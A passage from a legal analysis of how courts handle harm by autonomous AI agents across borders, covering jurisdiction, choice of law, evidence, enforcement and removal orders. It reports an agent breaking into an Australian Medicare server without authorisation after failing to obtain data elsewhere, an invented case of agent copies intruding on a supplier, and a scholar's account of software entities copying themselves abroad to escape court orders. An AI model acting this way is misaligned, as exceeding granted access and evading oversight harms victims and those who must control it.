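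Courts outside Europe have taken a similar approach. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a businessman sue in Victoria over an article on a server in New Jersey because people in Victoria had downloaded it. The US federal appeals court that covers Virginia held in *CareFirst* (2003) that using a web server in a state was a negligible connection with that state. The Brazilian partner could cite that decision if somebody sued it in Virginia, though a court might find that running thirty agents there is a stronger connection than hosting a website.

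The location of the victim's own server may matter more than the location of the operator's. If the supplier had kept its stock system with a cloud company in Singapore, the contractor could argue that the damage occurred there and only the financial consequences occurred in Australia. A server's location also matters to police who want to seize the machine. But in an ordinary claim against an operator, proving which country its chips were in will seldom be worth the cost.

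### Suing in the United States

A US court needs "personal jurisdiction" over a defendant, which normally means that the company is based in the state or has a connection with it related to the claim. The leading recent decision about the internet is the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin, who lived in California, used his phone to buy sportswear from a Californian retailer. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company behind the payment form, had secretly put tracking files on his phone and sold profiles of shoppers. Shopify conceded that it could tell the phone was in California.

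The court held that this was enough for a Californian court to hear the case, and overruled earlier decisions that had required a company to single out one state over others. In the wording that Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* reports, a platform's contacts with the state must be its "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". (Public Citizen's lawyers represented Briskin.)

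In January 2026, the trial court dismissed Briskin's claims because he had inferred what Shopify did in 2019 from practices he learned about in 2021. He may still amend his claims. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, objects that the appeal court changed the law based on allegations that later failed. He also cannot tell his students how Shopify could have avoided jurisdiction in California.

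The US Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the issue. Meta asked it to stop a suit by Vermont over Instagram's effects on young users, which Vermont's highest court had allowed, as Whitehurst (2026) reports in *Supreme Court lets Vermont’s Meta lawsuit proceed*. The question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*, was whether a business model that is the same everywhere can connect a company to one state. The justices declined to hear the appeal on 26 May (Insurance Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). That refusal does not settle the question, so courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states may still disagree with *Briskin*.

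*Briskin* fits an AI agent only loosely. Shopify designed software that did the same thing to every shopper, but an operator may tell a copy to find cheap paper and never learn which suppliers it visited. If the copy broke into a Californian company, the operator would argue that its connection to California arose by chance. The victim would reply that the operator chose to release an agent that could pick its own targets. The victim's argument seems stronger when the task plainly involved dealing with businesses across the country.

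Michalski (2018) argued in the *Utah Law Review* that courts need a separate doctrine for robots, "in robotam" jurisdiction, to supplement their power over persons. A robot has a body in one place, but a copy of an agent may use machines in several countries within a minute, so a similar doctrine for agents would have to base jurisdiction on something other than location.

The Australian supplier would use a US court mainly to sue the developer, which it can do in the developer's home state. Even there, the judge may decide that Australia is the more convenient place for the case. Since *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), US courts have given less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a local claimant's.

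### Which country's law decides the claim

A court that can hear a case may have to apply another country's law. Courts in nearly all EU countries follow the Rome II Regulation. Under Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, regardless of where the wrongdoer acted. There are two exceptions. If the claimant and the defendant are both based in the same country, that country's law applies. If the wrong is manifestly more closely connected with another country, that country's law applies instead. Neither exception fits the invented case, so a German court would decide the supplier's claim against the wholesaler under Australian law.

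Under Rome II, the governing law determines who is liable, how liability is divided and which presumptions help the claimant. The supplier therefore could not rely on section 830 of the German Civil Code, even in a German court, nor could it simply rely on *Summers* from California or *Fairchild* from England. Australia's High Court has not adopted the *Fairchild* rule, although state statutes give judges some discretion in exceptional cases.

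Australian law also departs from joint and several liability in most negligence claims for financial loss or property damage. Each wrongdoer owes only the share that the court considers just. If the contractor were insolvent, the supplier could not collect the contractor's share from the wholesaler.

For defective products, Article 5 of Rome II tells a court to look first to the law of the country where the victim is based, then to that of the country where the victim acquired the product, and finally to that of the country where the damage occurred. The court can use each law only if somebody marketed the product in that country. The supplier never acquired the agent, so the second step doesn't apply. The first and third both lead to Australia, whose law applies if the developer sells its agent there. If it doesn't, no step applies, and lawyers disagree about whether to go back to Article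 4. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in the country concerned can insist on its own country's law, though that defence looks weak for software sold worldwide.

Singapore has kept an older rule that a foreign wrong must normally be actionable under both its own law and the law of the place where the wrong occurred. Its Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in *Rickshaw Investments* (2006), though courts can make exceptions. Having to satisfy both laws matters little for an ordinary break-in, but more for a claim based on a legal theory that only one of the two countries accepts.

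### Foreign companies under EU law

Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU AI Act applies to a provider or deployer outside the Union if the output of its system "is used in the Union". According to a recital, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the act by sending work abroad. If the contractor's copies in Singapore recommend suppliers to the German wholesaler, and the wholesaler uses those recommendations in Germany, the act can apply to the contractor. If the contractor buys only for customers in Singapore, the act probably cannot apply. Where the servers are doesn't matter in either case.

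The act would not cover the supplier's loss, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives a human victim somebody to sue in Europe when the manufacturer is outside it. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are both liable alongside the manufacturer. If there is neither, the victim can sue a company that handled storage or delivery of the product. A distributor is liable if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

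These rules suit physical goods better than software. A German business may license an agent directly from a US website, with no intermediary who clearly counts as an importer. An authorised representative then matters a great deal. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint one, but a purchasing agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

### Getting evidence from abroad

The new cross-border powers over data belong mainly to police and prosecutors. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, requires communications and cloud companies within US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The act also allows agreements with other governments. An agreement with Australia, in force since January 2024, lets Australian authorities send orders directly to US companies, but only for offences with a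 maximum sentence of at least three years.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, works in a similar way. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that the location of the data is not decisive, and ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* says the obligation follows "the provider, not the server". A judicial authority in one member state can order a provider in another to produce evidence within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* adds that an authority can make the provider preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

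The system is still incomplete. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the regulation began to apply. It is also unclear which AI companies the regulation covers. It clearly covers a cloud company that stores customers' files, but a company that only answers requests to a model may argue that storage is not a defining part of its service.

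The regulation's official title, quoted in eucrim's *Spotlight E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*, limits it to criminal proceedings, so the supplier cannot use it for its own claim. Australian police would have to ask a European authority for help. But German prosecutors could investigate the break-in themselves, and a victim's lawyer can ask to inspect their file. For a business with a claim of 100,000 euros, inspecting that file may be the cheapest way to learn what a cloud company's records contain.

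Private claimants have slower ways to get evidence. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, an Australian court can send a request to a court in Germany, Brazil, Singapore or the United States. Germany does not allow broad searches for documents, so the supplier would have to specify the logs it wants. A US statute, section 1782, lets a foreign claimant ask a US court directly for evidence from a company in its district. The supplier could use it to seek evidence from the developer or the cloud company in Virginia, although US privacy law may prevent a cloud company from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Singapore's courts can order a company to disclose information before a lawsuit so that a victim can identify the wrongdoer.

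Speed matters because an operator may delete logs after a few months. Operators can also face conflicting legal obligations. Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data ordered by a foreign court, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. If one of the contractor's copies had run in Shanghai, a foreign court might be unable to obtain its log even if the log still existed.

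### Enforcing a judgment in another country

If the supplier wins in Australia, it still needs a Singapore court to enforce the judgment before it can collect from a bank account in Singapore. A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without a separate approval procedure, but no comparable system covers the five countries in the invented case. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention aims to create one. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023, and the United Kingdom joined in July 2025. As of July 2025, it did not apply in Australia, Brazil, Singapore or the United States. It covers only lawsuits that began after it took effect in both countries concerned.

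The convention would be poorly suited to this claim in any case. It requires countries to enforce a judgment only if the case had one of the listed connections with the court that decided it. For wrongs outside a contract, the list covers death, injury and damage to tangible property caused by an act in the country of the court. Copied price lists and lost profits are not tangible property, and the operators acted from abroad. The supplier would have a stronger claim to enforcement if the defendant were based in the country where it lost the case, or had argued the case there without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. The convention does not cover temporary orders to stop an agent.

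National rules therefore decide the matter, and they differ in ways that affect where the supplier should sue.

| Defendant | Law its home court would probably apply | Whether its home court would enforce an Australian judgment |
|---|---|---|
| German wholesaler | Australian | Probably, if Australia treats similar German judgments alike |
| Brazilian partner | Probably Australian | Possibly, after approval by Brazil's Superior Court of Justice |
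| Singapore contractor | Australian and Singaporean together | Only if the contractor took part in the case or had a presence in Australia |
| US developer | Depends on the state | Depends on the state and on the developer's links with Australia |

Before enforcing an Australian judgment, German courts check whether the Australian court would have had jurisdiction under German rules. Damage in Australia can meet that test, but damage alone is not enough under Singapore's rules. The contractor could therefore ignore the Australian case and lose it without putting its money at home at risk.

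### Orders to remove every copy

A victim may care less about compensation than about stopping the agent. Courts have decided similar questions about web pages, which are also easy to copy. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a Canadian manufacturer accused a former distributor of selling its technology as the distributor's own. The distributor left the province and kept selling online. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide, although nobody accused Google of wrongdoing. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States.

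The EU's Court of Justice allows worldwide removal orders but does not require them. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), it held that a person's right under EU law to have search results removed does not extend to every country, though national authorities may order worldwide removal. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), it allowed an Austrian court to order the worldwide removal of an insulting post about a politician, within the limits of international law. The order could cover identical posts by anybody, as well as posts with equivalent content if Facebook could recognise them without making its own judgement.

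Australia's Federal Court was more cautious in *eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp* (2024). The regulator wanted X to hide a video of a Sydney church stabbing from all users, but X had blocked it only for those in Australia. The judge refused to extend a temporary order, partly because a worldwide ban would override other countries' decisions about what their residents may see.

An order against an intruding agent should meet less resistance than an order against speech, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime almost everywhere, while a video may be lawful in one country and illegal in another. In *Equustek*, the Canadian court similarly relied on Google's failure to show that the order would make it break another country's law. However, an order to delete all hundred copies would punish two businesses whose copies did nothing wrong. Following the Austrian case, a court could instead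 make a narrower order covering the intruder, its descendants and any copies with the same dangerous instructions or keys. A host could recognise an exact copy from its hash, but might need an expert to decide whether a modified fork was equivalent.

The court should also require that a copy of each agent's state and logs be saved before deletion, or the evidence will be lost. It can effectively order only those within its reach. If all hundred copies send their requests to the developer's servers, a US court could stop them all with one order. If the model is freely downloadable, no single company can stop every copy, and a court can at best get the model removed from the main websites that offer it.

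### A company that copies itself abroad

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes how software could escape a court by moving to another country. The paper concerns legal entities with no human controllers, which therefore lack the human owners that Arbel and colleagues require of an algorithmic corporation. If such an entity learned that its home country intended to act against it, it could form an identical company in a second country, copy its software there and dissolve the first company. A human owner would have to move abroad to get the same result. LoPucki found that forming a company could take as little as an hour in some places and cost as little as 70 dollars in others.

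The entity can set up companies in several countries before it runs into legal trouble. If it has companies in three countries and loses one to a court order and another to a seizure of assets, the third can keep operating. LoPucki also imagined ten countries that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning such entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the countries decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65 per cent.

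LoPucki doubted that legislators could close this escape route. Countries and US states compete for registration fees, and an entity registered in one place can usually do business in another. He cited *Centros* (1999), in which the European Court of Justice required Denmark to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain. Secrecy adds to the problem. In an experiment he described, the researcher Jason Sharman emailed 54 firms in 22 countries that set up companies for clients, and 17 were willing to form one without independent proof of his identity. A US bill to make companies disclose their owners had, by one estimate, a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025.

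Bayern, whose work on companies without human members prompted LoPucki's article, noted LoPucki's alarm but put off discussing the dangers. He also wrote in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that his legal techniques would probably need to succeed in only one jurisdiction. That supports LoPucki's point, because one permissive country could supply companies to the rest of the world.

The best reply is that a company needs more than a registration. LoPucki himself accepted that a government can seize assets within its territory and make foreign companies meet conditions before they do business there. An entity that dissolves in Germany and registers again on an island still needs a bank, customers and a supplier of the computing power that Arbel and colleagues emphasise. If they refuse to deal with it, the new company is of very little use.

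Copying the software does not duplicate the entity's money. If the entity transfers its funds to a successor abroad to avoid a debt, creditors may be able to have the transfer reversed, though cryptocurrency makes this harder. This argument is weakest for agents that run on stolen or privately owned hardware and do not need a bank's services.

Governments that require AI agents to register before trading could recognise each other's registries. An agent registered in Singapore could then trade in Germany without a second registration, provided Singapore had checked its owner, would reveal that owner to a German court, and would cancel the registration if the agent did serious harm. Ports similarly accept ships under foreign flags but can inspect and detain unsafe ones. They need this power because owners often register ships in countries with lenient rules, and automatic recognition would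 invite agents' owners to do the same. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, thought it unlikely that countries would even standardise their company law. But a registry system could start with a few large markets, since an agent shut out of those would lose most of its possible customers.

### How the EU, US, China and Singapore treat agents

None of the four jurisdictions has a general law that gives each copy of an agent an identifier and names the person who must pay for its acts. Each has come closest to such a law in a different way.

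| | Identity of agents | Responsibility for harm |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, but not which copy | Makers of defective software, plus each country's law on fault |
| United States | Voluntary federal standards in preparation | State law, such as California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy |
| China | Filing of certain algorithms with the internet regulator, which also wants a public look-up platform for agents | Ordinary civil law, with regulatory duties on providers |
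| Singapore | Voluntary guidance that favours an identity for each agent | Ordinary contract and negligence law; organisations remain accountable for their agents |

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework that gives guidance on AI agents. China's rules are backed by the most direct government control. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, adds provisions on AI and covers more conduct abroad.

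Kurtz and Krawiecka's description of the European, US and Chinese approaches as fundamentally incompatible is too strong for identity alone. A company could probably satisfy all four systems on identity by giving every copy an identifier, recording its operator and telling users that it is an AI. The systems conflict when one government demands records that another forbids the company to release. A victim's right to compensation depends mostly on where the damage occurred, not on where the operator registered its agent.

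### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A case from 2026 raised several of these problems. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI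 said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not detect the AI agent. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident. Prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

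Once OpenAI had spoken, the responsible company was easy to identify, because OpenAI had both built and run the agent. An Australian court would have had a good basis for hearing a civil claim, since the affected system belonged to an Australian agency. Australia's computer crime laws can cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, but a criminal case would be harder. The basic offence requires somebody who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, whereas OpenAI's staff had asked for research on spending.

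Evidence was the weakest point, because OpenAI held the agent's instructions and the record of what it did, and for almost twelve weeks Australia had no reason to ask for them. Investigators cannot use the CLOUD Act agreement between Australia and the United States if they do not know that anything has happened. A duty to report such incidents promptly would have helped more than any rule on jurisdiction. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

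### Where the supplier should sue

If the supplier can show that the intruder belonged to the contractor, it should sue in Singapore. The court there clearly has jurisdiction over the contractor, can order it to produce its logs, and can enforce a judgment against its assets. The supplier would have to establish liability under both Singaporean and Australian law, but a careless operator whose copy broke into a business would probably be liable under both. Suing in Australia would be more convenient, but the supplier might well be unable to collect on the judgment. If the intruder was one of the wholesaler's copies, Germany is the safest choice for the same reasons.

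The decision is much harder if nobody knows whose copy it was. Only an Australian court could readily hear the claims against all three operators together and compare their records. If the supplier sues each operator in its home country, each can blame the two that are absent. Each judge might then decide that the intruder probably belonged to somebody else, and the supplier would get nothing even if everyone agreed that it was one of the hundred copies. Three foreign lawsuits could also cost more than the 100,000 euros at stake.

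The supplier should therefore spend money first on finding the operator. It can report the break-in to the police, ask all three companies and their hosts to keep their logs, and apply for disclosure in Singapore and the United States. If the developer runs the model, the supplier should also go to a court in the developer's home state to stop further break-ins in the meantime, because the developer can cut off a copy in Frankfurt, Virginia or Singapore without an order from any other country.
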